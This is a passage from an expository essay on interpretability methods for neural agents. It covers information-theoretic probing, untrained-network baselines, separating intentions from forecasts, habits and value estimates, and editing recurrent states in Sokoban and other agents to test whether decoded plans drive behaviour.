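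$$\mathbb{E}[-\log q(Y \mid S)] = H(Y \mid S) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)\big].$$

The first term is the uncertainty that a perfect reader of the state would still have. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones and is never negative. The probe with the lowest expected loss therefore gives the best estimate of the information in the state, however complicated the probe is. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that there is no real difference between a probe learning a task and a representation encoding the answer.

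This argument is sound if the question is how much information the state contains. But a perfect probe would score 100 per cent whether the state held the two signs or their product, so we can't tell from its score whether the network has already computed the turn. Pimentel and colleagues recognise this limitation and call for a formal definition of how easy information is to extract.

### Measuring difficulty in bits

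Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose a measure of this kind. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the recorded states, but only Alice has the route labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the route is easy to learn from the states, she can send a short message.

In the online version, Alice sends the labels in $S$ blocks. Bob has no trained probe for the first block of $n_1$ labels, so each label costs $\log_2 K$ bits when there are $K$ routes. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next block. The total length is

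$$L = n_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(\text{labels in block } i+1 \mid \text{states in block } i+1),$$

where $\theta_i$ are the probe's weights after training on the first $i$ blocks.

Suppose one LSTM stores the turn in a single entry, while another keeps only the two signs. The investigator fits a probe with a hidden layer to 800 episodes from each LSTM, using one state per episode. The table gives the code length of each block in bits.

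| Episodes | Turn stored | Only the signs stored |
|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 50 | 50 |
| 51–100 | 20 | 50 |
| 101–200 | 30 | 90 |
| 201–400 | 50 | 120 |
| 401–800 | 100 | 120 |
| Total | 250 | 430 |

By the last block, the probe does nearly as well on both states, so a single accuracy score might show little difference between them. But the probe needs many more examples when it has to learn how the signs combine, and this adds 180 bits to the message.

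Voita and Titov trained a probe with two hidden layers on ELMo's first LSTM layer. It scored 97.5 per cent on real part-of-speech labels and 91.9 per cent on random ones. The difference was much clearer in the online code lengths, which were 96 kilobits for the real labels and 515 for the random ones. They also found that code lengths changed little across ten probe settings.

Their other method, the variational code, includes the probe's weights directly in the code length. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes its two parts as the log loss and a penalty for how far the distribution over the weights moves from a prior. The variational code gave similar results, at 85 and 470 kilobits.

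A short code shows that the probe learned the route easily, which is closer to the original question than accuracy is. But it doesn't show whether the LSTM or the probe computed the route, since a nonlinear probe might learn to combine two clearly stored signs from very few examples. Barez and colleagues recommend using simple probes where possible and description length to weigh accuracy against complexity. They advise particular caution when a linear probe fails and a nonlinear one succeeds.

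### What an untrained LSTM remembers

An LSTM with random weights has no learned plan, but its state still depends on its past inputs. If the random weights are small, its forget gates are close to 0.5, which would leave almost nothing of the sign in version (a) after ten steps. Many programs initialize the forget gate's bias to 1, which raises the gate to about 0.73, so an initial 0.855 would shrink only to 0.037. A probe can amplify a value that small with a large weight, unless variation from the walls obscures it.

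To test whether the probe reads the intention or computes it, the investigator should feed an untrained LSTM the observations and actions recorded from the trained agent's episodes, and train a probe on its hidden states with the trained agent's route as the label. If the untrained network controlled the agent instead, the routes would differ and the probe's scores on the two networks would not be comparable.

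Suppose a probe in version (b) scores 92 per cent on the trained state and 85 per cent on the untrained one. The untrained LSTM's state retains traces of the sidesteps, and the probe adds them up. Only the 7-point difference can be evidence of anything the agent learned to store.

Using a linear probe does not prevent the probe from computing the intention itself. Each entry of a random LSTM's state is a nonlinear mixture of past inputs, and a linear probe may be able to combine 256 of these mixtures into the product of the two signs. It would then effectively be a nonlinear probe of the input history, with the random network as its hidden layer.

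This baseline can be very strong. Hewitt and Liang ran an untrained LSTM on ELMo's trained word vectors, and a linear probe of its state identified parts of speech with 96.3 per cent accuracy, only 0.9 points below the trained first layer. Training the LSTM made a much bigger difference for grammatical dependencies, where the untrained LSTM scored 79.9 per cent and the trained layer 89.7. Because the word vectors were already trained, these gaps measure only what training the LSTM added. In an agent, the investigator could likewise keep the trained vision layers and randomise only the LSTM.

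According to Hewitt and Liang, Zhang and Bowman found in 2018 that probes on untrained LSTMs predicted parts of speech almost as well as probes on trained ones, but fell clearly behind when the probes had fewer training examples. Word identities were easiest to recover from the untrained networks, which suggests that probes on those networks relied more on memorising words. An investigator should therefore compare trained and untrained agents at several training-set sizes, using several random initialisations. This test is much stricter than Mon-Williams and colleagues' random-noise baseline, because noise contains no information about the episode.

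Subtracting the untrained score can still understate what training changed. ELMo's trained second layer beat the untrained LSTM by only 0.3 points on part-of-speech tagging, but its selectivity was 31.4, compared with 20.6 for the untrained LSTM. Hewitt and Liang argue that the probe could rely less on word identity in the trained layer, so it must have used something the network had learned.

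## Is the decoded variable an intention, or a forecast, a habit or a value estimate?

A probe on the fork agent's state may still predict the coming turn after the investigator has ruled out clues in the current view, leaks between episodes and computation by the probe itself. The state then contains a real signal that goes with turning left. It could be a commitment to the left route, but it could also be a forecast, a habit or an estimate of how good each route is. (All fork-task numbers in this section are illustrative.)

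A commitment is a stored route that guides the agent's later actions until something makes it reconsider. A forecast is an estimate of what will happen, whether or not the agent is trying to bring it about. A habit is a pattern across episodes, such as turning left after every blue entrance wherever the reward is. In that case, the probe may only be detecting the memory of a blue entrance. A value estimate is the reward the network predicts, perhaps 0.8 from the left route and 0.6 from the right. If the agent usually takes the better route, the difference between these estimates predicts which way it will turn.

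Only a commitment is close to the ordinary meaning of intention. The broader definition used in probing would also cover a value estimate that determines the turn, but not a forecast that has no effect on behaviour.

### Blocked routes, moved rewards and unfamiliar states

In ordinary episodes, an intention, a forecast, a habit and a value estimate can all produce the same probe output, so the investigator has to change the task to tell them apart. The table shows the result expected for each if the probe output was "left" before the change. In the last column, the program moves the agent two squares into the right branch and then gives back control.

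| Reading | A wall closes the left branch | The reward moves to the right | The agent is in the right branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Stays "left" until the agent gives up on that route | Stays "left" until the agent changes its route | Stays "left", and the agent turns back |
| Forecast | Changes once the agent sees the wall, even if it keeps trying | Matches the route the agent will probably take | Matches the branch where the agent will probably end up |
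| Habit | Stays "left", and the agent walks into the wall | Stays "left", and so does the agent | Stays "left", whatever the agent does next |
| Value estimate | Changes to "right" as the left route loses its value | Changes to "right", even if the agent still goes left | Depends on the rewards and the remaining distances |

None of these changes can affect the probe's output until the agent has observed them. The agent should also have encountered occasional walls and moved rewards during training, because otherwise a strange output may only reflect an unfamiliar input.

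Forecasts of the agent's own behaviour are the hardest to tell from commitments, because an accurate forecast changes whenever the agent changes course. It helps to separate what the agent tries to do from what happens to it. Suppose the floor at the fork sometimes slides right and carries the agent along, even when it steers left. Once the agent has seen the floor moving, a forecast of where it will end up should change to "right", but a commitment should stay at "left" for as long as the agent keeps steering that way. A forecast of the agent's own steering would also stay at "left", and only editing the decoded variable in the hidden state could show whether the steering depends on it.

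Moving the agent into the right branch can distinguish a commitment from a value estimate. Suppose the left route ends in a reward of 1 and the right route in a reward of 0.8, both five steps beyond the fork, and each step multiplies a reward's value by 0.9. At the fork, the left route is worth 0.59 and the right route 0.47. Two squares into the right branch, the left reward is seven steps away and worth 0.48, while the right reward is three steps away and worth 0.58. The value estimates now favour the right, but an agent committed to the left route would turn back. An agent that keeps going may never have been committed, or it may have sensibly reconsidered.

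The investigator can also change the rewards without changing which route is better. If the right reward is 0.9 instead of 0.8, the two routes differ in value by only 0.06 at the fork, and if it is 0.1, they differ by 0.53. A signal for the value difference should be much stronger in the second case, while a simple stored "left" should be the same in both. Correlated decision variables also complicated the search for action values in the striatum. The test is not decisive, because a network could store its commitments more strongly when the choice is easy.

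### Deaths that OpenAI Five escaped

In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman and colleagues trained probes on the agent's LSTM hidden state to predict its team's objectives. They used the same probe design and hidden state to predict when the enemy would destroy a friendly building and when the agent's character would die.

The scores for predicting enemy objectives kept improving until the end of training, long after the scores for the team's own objectives had peaked. The hidden state therefore contains useful forecasts of attacks that the agent does not intend and would rather prevent. This means that a high score is no evidence of an intention, although the predictions of the team's own attacks could still reflect intentions.

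The death predictions are an even clearer example. In one series of screenshots, the predicted chance of death rises sharply as enemies chase a character, then falls when the character narrowly escapes. The escape doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, since a likely death is not certain. But an investigator who treated the decoded event as a goal would have concluded that the agent was trying to die when it was fleeing.

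One way to tell these cases apart is to test whether the agent's actions make the predicted event more likely. The investigator could save the game when the prediction rises, then restart it 100 times with the agent in control and 100 times with a much weaker player. If the character dies in 30 of the agent's games and 70 of the weaker player's, the agent is making the predicted death less likely. If an enemy tower falls in 80 of the agent's games and 20 of the weaker player's, the agent is helping to destroy it. The second result would rule out a forecast of something beyond the agent's influence, but not a habit or a value estimate, since these can also lead an agent to destroy towers.

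In the second match against OG, the probes stopped predicting an attack on a tower once an enemy character came to defend it. This is the closest thing in the study to a blocked route. The prediction could have changed because the team gave up its plan, or because the probes were decoding a forecast that took the defender into account. These explanations differ in whether the prediction changed before or after the team stopped trying to attack, but the published snapshots are about half a minute apart, which is too coarse to show the order.

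A value estimate could also explain why the probes worked so far ahead. OpenAI Five's training discounted future rewards by a factor of 1 − 1/6300 per step, so a reward 90 seconds away still counted for about 90 per cent of its full value. Destroying towers earned reward, so representing which towers will soon fall would help a network estimate its future reward, even if it has no separate plan to destroy them.

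### Value estimates in a navigating robot

A real robot provides a clearer example of a value estimate. In *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025) trained a network with a GRU memory in simulation to steer a robot to a given position, then ran 262 episodes with a physical robot. Training with PPO also produced a critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward from the GRU's hidden state.

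In one episode, the robot could take either of two routes and headed for a door that people were blocking. It turned south, and the critic's estimate fell. It then looked for a way north through some glass panels and found none, and the estimate became negative. When the robot gave up and turned back, the estimate jumped at once, well before the robot reached the goal through the other door. At the goal, the estimate was 2.5, the reward for success.

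Janny and colleagues conclude that the value estimate is related to long-term planning. The jump supports this, because the robot was no closer to success when it changed direction than a moment earlier. But the critic produces a single number for the whole situation, so it can show that the robot's prospects have improved, not which door the robot is going to use.

The value estimate and the route are also hard to separate in principle, because the critic estimates the reward that the agent will receive if it continues to behave as it normally does:

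$$V^\pi(h) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k r_{t+k} \,\Big|\, h_t = h,\ \pi\Big].$$

A value estimate is the discounted reward the agent can expect under its current policy, so it depends partly on what the agent is likely to do. Suppose the current route is worth 0.2 and an alternative is worth 0.9. If the agent has a 10 per cent chance of switching, the expected value is 0.27. If that chance rises to 90 per cent, the expected value rises to 0.83, although nothing in the environment has changed. A sudden jump in value can therefore reflect either a new commitment or better prospects.

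This was a single episode that the researchers analysed afterwards, so it is only an illustration. They also report no evidence of correct long-term plans in their experiments. The robot sometimes followed long routes that a person would quickly have recognised as hopeless.

Janny and colleagues did find signs of shorter plans. In simulated buildings new to the network, a linear probe predicted the robot's position about six seconds ahead with an average error of 0.77 metres. They argue that this requires a plan in the hidden state, because the robot's position depends on its future actions. But the network also receives an estimate of the robot's current velocity, and a robot that keeps moving in the same direction is easy to predict for a few seconds. A baseline that assumed constant velocity would show how much of the probe's accuracy depends on a plan. A second probe had an error of 0.44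 metres, but it also received the goal and the robot's future action just before the predicted moment.

### When the agent picks the worse route

Another way to separate value from choice is to test the probe on the agent's mistakes. Suppose the fork agent takes the better route in 240 of 300 episodes and the worse one in 60. A probe that reads only the value difference, without error, would predict 80 per cent of the turns correctly, which could be mistaken for a noisy readout of an intention. But it would be wrong on all 60 mistakes. If a probe predicts most of those 60 turns correctly, the state must contain information about the choice beyond the relative values.

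Language-model agents often choose a worse move than the one a value probe decodes as best. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, had three models navigate 5 × 5 grids, seeing only the four neighbouring squares at each step. They trained linear probes on the models' hidden states to predict the value of each move, based on the shortest path to the goal given what the model had seen so far. In 34.2 to 58.3 per cent of states, depending on the model, the probe identified the best move but the model chose a worse one. The model chose the best move when the probe failed to identify it in at most 1.8 per cent of states. For the smallest model, the decoded best move matched the model's own choice in at most 40 per cent of states, so a value probe would have predicted its moves poorly.

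The probe may have computed part of the ranking itself. Luo and colleagues found that a linear probe could also recover the known part of the map with very high accuracy, and on such a small grid, the positions of a few obstacles largely determine the best move. However, the probe also worked in cases that required a detour, where a simple measure of distance to the goal gave the wrong answer. Either way, the models often failed to choose well even though their internal state contained enough information to do so.

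### Habits and the states an agent visits

Habits can make a probe look better than it is by limiting which states the agent visits. The agents that each had a favourite landmark are an extreme case. Checking the majority-class rate for each agent is enough to detect their habits, but more varied habits are harder to notice.

Suppose a corridor has four forks in a row, with 16 possible routes. The agent turns left at every fork in 48 per cent of episodes and right at every fork in another 48 per cent. A probe that decodes only the first turn and predicts the same turn at the other three forks gets the whole route right 96 per cent of the time, twice the majority-class rate. If all 16 routes were equally common, the same rule would be right only 12.5 per cent of the time. The high score reflects the agent's habits, and the hidden state may contain no information about the later turns.

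Allchin tested for this in his study of hidden automata, which here are simple machines that move between a few states according to a sequence of symbols. The agent sees the symbols but not the machine's state. It chooses about half of the symbols, the program chooses the rest at random, and the agent gets a reward only if the machine ends in certain states. Most of the agents used a GRU. Allchin probed each network for the machine's current state, first on episodes the agent had played itself (on-policy) and then on episodes in which every symbol was random (off-policy).

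He ran the test on 153 automata and counted a probe as failing if its average recovery was below 0.5. The probes failed for 106 automata on the agents' own episodes and for 112 on random episodes. Ten automata had passed only because of the states their agents tended to visit, while four that had failed on the agents' own episodes passed on random ones. The effect was large for some tasks. In one, the machine's state was the remainder when a binary number is divided by five, and recovery fell from 0.48 to 0.26.

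The agents had visited at least 93 per cent of the machine's states on average, so the problem was mainly how often they visited each one. The off-policy score could also be lower because a network may work less well on unfamiliar sequences. That is less of a concern here, because about half of the symbols were random during training too.

Random play needs some adjustment to test for an intention. The machine's state has a correct value no matter who chooses the symbols, but a random route is not one the agent chose. In the fork task, the program could make random moves for the first five steps, then give control back to the agent and use the agent's later turn as the label. This puts the agent in states it would rarely reach by itself but still lets it choose the turn.

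### Information that happens to be useful later

A network may also store something for its present task that happens to predict the future. The fork agent might keep track of which wall it is following only to avoid bumping into it. If agents that follow the left wall usually turn left, a probe can predict the turn from the stored wall.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call such traces breadcrumbs and contrast them with pre-caching, in which the network computes something that is useless for the current word because it will help with later ones. Normally, an error on a later word also adjusts the computations at earlier words during training. Their test uses what they call myopic training, in which errors adjust only the computation at the current word, so the network is not trained to prepare for later ones.

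They first tried this on an artificial task that rewards preparation. At each position $n$, the network receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. It has to output

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n.$$

The sine of $10x_n$ is useless at position $n$ but may be needed at the next ten positions. With $p = 0.1$, ordinary training reached a loss of 0.016, while myopic training reached only 0.97. Always answering 0 gives a loss of 1.26. Linear probes also found the sine in the ordinary network's first layer, before it was useful.

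On natural text, Wu and colleagues found much less pre-caching in small models such as GPT-2, so most of what these models' hidden states contain about later words is probably breadcrumbs. Pre-caching was more important in larger models, such as one with 2.8 billion parameters.

OpenAI Five's probes predicted objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead, but errors adjusted the LSTM's earlier computations only up to 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds, back. An error a minute later therefore could not directly train the LSTM to store useful information now. The network did have to estimate future reward at each moment, and whether a tower is about to fall matters for that estimate. The probes may therefore have found information computed to estimate value rather than an intention. But the network may still have stored plans, because later rewards affected which actions it learned, and a way of storing plans learned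 over two seconds could keep working for much longer.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) supports the breadcrumbs explanation for a newer language model, Gemma 2. Linear predictors of words up to five positions ahead relied less on features that appeared to be pre-cached than on features with a direct use. This is a correlation measured on general text, where planning may seldom be necessary, though the paper calls it strong evidence. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), hidden states contained information mainly about the next few symbols when the model generated strings from an artificial grammar, but about much later symbols when it had to find a path.

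### Rhymes and stories

Rhyming poems are a useful test because the end of the second line has to fit a word in the first. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) first ran a negative control in which models from three families continued general text. They trained linear probes to predict the words the models would write. The probes became less accurate the further ahead they predicted, and at eight tokens (words or parts of words) they did no better than a baseline that used only token frequency.

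They then gave the models the first line of a couplet and probed the hidden state at the line break for the word that would end the second line. This word came eight tokens later on average, but the probes predicted it far better than they had predicted general text at the same distance. Probes at the line break also did better than probes at later positions in the second line, which were closer to the rhyme. Their advantage over probes at the first word of the second line grew from 0.11 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 0.38 in the largest. In the Qwen and Llama families, this advantage was clear only in the largest models.

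The control shows that probes cannot predict an arbitrary word eight tokens ahead. It doesn't show that the models had chosen a rhyme, because a rhyme is much easier to guess from the preceding text than an ordinary word is. If the first line ends in "fright", the second is likely to end in "night" or "light". Ma and Rui point out that the state at the line break may simply encode the sound of "fright", without the model later using that information from that position. The fork task with a sign has the same ambiguity, because the probe can predict the turn from the memory of the sign. When Ma and Rui replaced the hidden state at the line break, only the largest Gemma model's rhymes changed substantially.

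Stories leave the model much more freedom. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four models write 500 stories each and used another model to identify 23,355 important events. They labelled each event by whether it changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. At the end of each event, linear probes predicted the labels of events that had not yet begun.

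In every model, the probes beat a constant guess for at least the next four events. Jung and colleagues also trained predictors on numerical summaries of the story's text up to the same point. The table gives average precision for the next event. Average precision measures how well a predictor ranks the events that have a label above those that don't.

| Model | Hidden-state probe | Gain over a constant guess | Gain over the better text predictor |
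|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 0.701 | 0.229 | 0.090 |
| Qwen | 0.643 | 0.213 | 0.041 |
| Gemma | 0.754 | 0.282 | 0.081 |
| Mistral | 0.656 | 0.190 | 0.081 |

For events after the next one, the probes did not reliably beat both text predictors in any model. The longer-range predictions may therefore come from what the story already contains. An unresolved quarrel makes a change in a relationship likely, whether or not the model has a plan for how it will end. Habits could contribute too, because every story came from the same instruction to write a long story. If a model usually reconciles its characters near the end, a probe can predict the reconciliation from how far the story has progressed.

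Jung and colleagues do not claim that the signal reflects a dedicated planning process, and they note that one finished story can't show how a model represents the alternatives. A next step could be to stop each story at the same point and have both the original model and a different one continue it many times. If the two models' continuations contained the same kinds of events equally often, the text so far would probably explain the probe's predictions. If they differed, and the probe matched only the original model's continuations, the hidden state would more likely contain information about where that model tends to take the story.

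## Does the agent act on what the probe decodes?

To test whether an agent uses what a probe decodes, researchers edit the agent's recurrent state during an episode and check whether its behaviour changes to match. In Sokoban agents, editing the decoded box routes often redirects the boxes. Edits built from several other accurate probes have had very little effect, and it is often unclear whether the agent does not use the information or the edit was poor.

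### From a probe to an edit

The simplest way to make the state look more like class $k$ is to add the linear probe's weight vector for that class, $w_k$. Bush and colleagues did this to the 32 numbers of cell state $g$ at a chosen Sokoban square:

$$g' = g + w_k.$$

This always raises the probe's score for class $k$ (the product $w_k \cdot g$) by $\lVert w_k \rVert^2$, which may be too little in one state and far too much in another. Taufeeque and colleagues instead set a target score $\alpha$ and make the smallest change that reaches it. If $h$ stands for all the activations that the probe reads and $p$ is its weight vector, the edit is

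$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\; \alpha - h \cdot p).$$

The shortest change must be parallel to $p$, because any movement perpendicular to $p$ makes the change longer without affecting the score. Adding $tp$ to the state raises the score by $t\lVert p \rVert^2$, which gives the formula. If the score is already above $\alpha$, the edit leaves the state unchanged.

Suppose the fork agent's state has only two numbers and the probe predicts "left" when the score is positive. Let $p = (2, 1)$, so $\lVert p \rVert^2 = 5$. All fork-task numbers in this section are illustrative. The table compares the two edits in three states, with $\alpha = 1.5$.

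| State | Score | After adding $p$ | Score | After the smallest edit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | −1 | (1, 2) | 4 | (0, 1.5) | 1.5 |
| (−3, 1) | −5 | (−1, 2) | 0 | (−0.4, 2.3) | 1.5 |
| (2, 0) | 4 | (4, 1) | 9 | (2, 0) | 4 |

Adding $p$ leaves the second state undecided and pushes the third, which the probe already classified as "left", much further than necessary.

When the probe has several classes, Taufeeque and colleagues raise the desired class's score to $\alpha$ and set the others to zero. The classes' weight vectors usually overlap, so changing one score also changes the others, and the investigator has to solve for all of them together.

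In an LSTM, the effect of an edit also depends on which vector the investigator changes. The network computes a new $h$ from $c$ at every step, so an edit to $h$ can last only through its effect on the next step's gates and candidate. An edit to $c$ lasts until the forget gate erases it. But if the output gate is almost closed along the corridor, the edit will hardly affect the agent's next move, even if it reverses the turn at the fork, so the investigator should measure the turn itself.

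### Checking that the edit did not just cause damage

A large enough change to the state will alter almost any agent's behaviour. To show that the direction of the edit matters, the investigator repeats it with random vectors of the same length. The investigator should also try a range of strengths and check that the edited agent can still do the task.

Suppose the agent would turn left in every test episode, and the investigator edits its state towards "right" at step 5. The table gives percentages of all episodes.

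| Strength | Turns right, probe vector | Turns right, random vectors | Reaches the fork, probe vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 12 | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 71 | 3 | 99 |
| 4 | 88 | 14 | 93 |
| 8 | 32 | 30 | 61 |

The evidence is clearest at strength 2, because the probe vector works far better than random vectors and the agent still walks normally. At strength 8, many agents never reach the fork, and those that do turn right about half the time, whichever vector the investigator used.

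Choosing the best strength and reporting its success rate on the same episodes makes the edit look slightly better than it is. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this by choosing strengths on 125 examples and testing them on another 125. They studied language models trained on both text and images, and removed the direction that separates the average representation of text from that of images. In Chameleon-7B, this reduced accuracy on navigation problems described in words by 27.6 percentage points and raised accuracy on logical expressions by 5.6 points. None of 101 random directions produced as large a difference between the two tasks.

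Random vectors need a further adjustment when the edit removes a direction instead of adding one. A state of length 10 in 256 dimensions typically extends only about 0.6 along a random direction but may extend much further along the probe's direction, in which case removing the random direction changes the state much less. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared their direction with others that removed the same amount of the state's energy (its squared length). Removing their direction reduced navigation accuracy by 15.2 points more than accuracy on the logic task, while removing the matched directions reduced navigation accuracy by 1.9 points less than logic accuracy.

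Lowering an agent's score by editing its hidden state is not evidence that it uses the decoded information unless its behaviour also changes in the predicted way. In the cooking game Overcooked, Cao added a vector for "dish" to the 64-number hidden state of a recurrent agent. The team's score fell by 20 points, but *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* acknowledges that the reason was unclear. The agent may have been looking for a dish, or the edit may simply have disrupted its play.

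### Making a Sokoban agent take the long way

Bush and colleagues tested their edits on handmade Sokoban levels that the agent could solve by a short or a long route. Without an edit, it took the short one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route, so an edit that merely disrupted the agent and made it fail the level did not count.

In some levels, all the boxes and targets were in one part of the board, and the agent could walk there by a short or a long route. The researchers added the vector for NEVER to squares on the short route. At the first square of the long route, they added the vector for the direction from which the agent would enter. In other levels, three boxes stood next to targets and a fourth could be pushed to its target by a short or a long route. They added the NEVER vector along the short route and the vector for a push direction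 at the fourth box's starting square. They repeated the NEVER edits at every step and the direction edit until the agent or box had made the move.

There were 200 levels of each type. The table gives the success rate in per cent, averaged over five trained or five random probes, with the standard deviation across probes.

| Edited layer | Agent's path, probe | Agent's path, random | Box's path, probe | Box's path, random |
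|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 ± 0.5 | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 56.2 ± 1.4 | 31.5 ± 13.9 |
| 2 | 90.1 ± 1.9 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 72.7 ± 1.1 | 30.9 ± 25.8 |
| 3 | 98.8 ± 0.0 | 27.8 ± 37.9 | 80.6 ± 2.4 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often. The five random probes in the third layer averaged 27.8 with a standard deviation of 37.9, so at least one of them must have redirected the agent in more than two-thirds of levels. Random vectors probably work because a large disturbance on the short path can make it unusable, leaving the long path as the only way to solve the level. Part of the trained probes' success may have the same cause.

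The difference in success rate between trained and random vectors is therefore more informative than the success rate alone. In the third layer, this difference is 71 points for the agent's path and 76.5 for the box's path, which is strong evidence that the direction of the edit matters. In the first layer, it is only about 25 points for the box's path.

Also, the 200 levels of each type were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs. If all eight versions of a design gave the same result, a success rate of 80.6 per cent would have a standard error of about 8 points, compared with 2.8 for 200 unrelated levels. The differences in the third layer are much too large for this to matter.

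Bush and colleagues decoded the plan again after the edits, and in their examples it had switched to the long route. They had marked a direction on only one square of that route, so the network must have filled in most of the rest. This suggests that the edits changed the plan and did not just push the agent off its path. They report further support from edits with other strengths and sets of squares, and from edits meant to help the agent solve levels it normally fails.

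### Single edits on difficult levels

Handmade levels with two good routes are an easy test, because the agent can follow the edit and still solve the puzzle. Taufeeque and colleagues tested their edits on difficult levels from a standard collection. They edited only the square that currently held the relevant box, target or agent, and measured how often the agent's behaviour changed as intended.

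The table gives their results in per cent, apart from the target score $\alpha$, which they chose separately for each probe.

| Probe | F1 | $\alpha$ | Average causal effect | Best-case effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4 | 30 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Agent direction | 72.3 | 10 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Next box | 74.2 | 40 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Next target | 54.3 | 30 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

Decoding scores predicted causal effects poorly. The probe for box directions had an F1 score only 12 points higher than the probe for the next box, but editing with it worked nine times as often as editing with the next-box probe.

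Many of the failed box edits specified a bad move. For example, the agent usually would not push a box against a wall if it would later have to move the box away from the wall to reach a target. The best-case measure allows for this by trying all three alternative directions and counting a success if any works without an obvious deadlock. But three attempts would raise the success rate anyway. If each had an independent 49.3 per cent chance of working, at least one would work 87 per cent of the time. The best-case figure of 82.5 per cent is therefore not good evidence that the edit works reliably when the requested move is sensible.

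The table has no figures for random vectors, which makes it harder to judge how much of the 49.3 per cent came from disturbing the agent. The weak results for the next box and next target partly make up for this, since those edits used similar or higher target scores and rarely produced the requested behaviour. But edits with equal target scores can change the state by different amounts, because the size of the change also depends on the length of $p$. Taufeeque and colleagues note that the agent began to act randomly when $\alpha$ was too high.

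### Why the two groups disagree about the agent's path

Edits to the agent's path succeeded in over 90 per cent of Bush and colleagues' levels but only 7.1 per cent of Taufeeque and colleagues' tests. The agents were similar, so differences between the experiments probably explain most of the gap.

In the handmade levels, the agent had one alternative route, which also solved the puzzle. On a difficult level, most changes of direction waste time or make the puzzle unsolvable, so an agent that uses its stored path may still reject a bad change to it.

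Bush and colleagues also changed more of the plan, marking the short path as unused on several squares at every step. When Taufeeque and colleagues changed the plan only at the agent's current square, the surrounding squares still encoded the original route. They suggest that this contradiction may explain some of their failed edits.

The two groups' labels also differ, because Taufeeque and colleagues' probe predicts how the agent will leave a square rather than how it will enter.

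An extra experiment by Taufeeque's group supports these explanations. In a level with one box and two equally good paths, their agent walked right for three steps, came back and went left. When they used the agent-direction probe to mark either path at the first step, the agent followed that path without turning back. The agent's decoded path can therefore influence its behaviour when the alternatives are equally good.

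Taufeeque and colleagues think the agent prioritizes its plan for the boxes and uses the plan for its own path as secondary guidance. This interpretation fits the large difference between the two probes on difficult levels. Bush and colleagues' results do not contradict it, because walking either way in their agent-path levels led to the same boxes and targets. Running both kinds of edit on both sets of levels would show how much of the disagreement comes from the levels and how much from the edits.

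### Accurate probes whose edits did little

Cao's probe in the three-corridor task was accurate by step 5. Cao added the probe's vector for one corridor to the observer's cell state, scaled to match the state's length. The observer's action probabilities shifted slightly at that step, but its longer-term behaviour did not change. Only the vector for the right-hand corridor shifted the probabilities more than a random vector did, with a shift 1.35 times as large.

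Cao treats this as a failure of the edit, but the task may also have hidden a real effect. The observer has its own assigned goal, so it should keep heading there even if it now believes its partner is going somewhere else. At most, it might wait to avoid a collision. A better test would use only episodes where the two agents could collide and measure whether the edited observer gives way.

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) reports a broader failure in a 27-million-parameter network that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes by repeatedly updating two internal states, one slow and one fast. Linear probes of the slow state detected with 88.3 per cent accuracy whether a digit clashed with another in its row, and with 95.7 per cent accuracy whether the network's path through a maze was valid.

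The researchers then removed the probe's direction from the state. For a direction $\hat{w}$ of length 1, the edit is

$$z \leftarrow z - (z \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}.$$

Removing the directions that the probes had found in the slow state had little effect on the answers, about the same as removing random directions, whereas setting the whole slow state to zero at every step reduced accuracy on Sudoku cells by 19.3 points. The network therefore depended on the slow state, but not on those particular directions.

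These probes predicted whether an answer was correct, not what the network would do. The network may store a draft solution, which would make a separate record of its mistakes unnecessary, so the result is weaker evidence about probes for routes or goals.

### Why an accurate probe can give a useless edit

The direction that best predicts a route may differ from the one the policy uses. In the two-number example, suppose the policy turns left when $q \cdot h$ is positive, with $q = (1, -2)$. Adding $p = (2, 1)$ to the state $(-1, 1)$ raises the probe's score from −1 to 4, but the policy's score stays at −3. The probe can still be accurate in ordinary episodes if the sign at the start of the corridor makes both scores rise and fall together. This is Cao's main explanation for the failed corridor edit.

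The direction a probe learns may also be partly arbitrary. Rodrigues and Kang compared probes trained with different random seeds. Some of the probes predicted whether a maze square was close to the goal with 84.9 per cent accuracy, but the average cosine between their directions was only 0.06 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). Either many different directions carried the information, or the probes were accurate largely because one answer was more common. In either case, there was little reason to expect that editing one of these directions would change the network's behaviour.

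Later steps can also undo the edit. A change to $c$ soon fades unless the forget gate is close to 1, and a network can correct the change by recomputing its plan from its observations. In a nearly empty Sokoban level, Taufeeque and colleagues used the box-direction probe to impose a roundabout route for four steps, and the agent followed it. When they stopped editing at the fifth step, the agent found a shorter route and took it.

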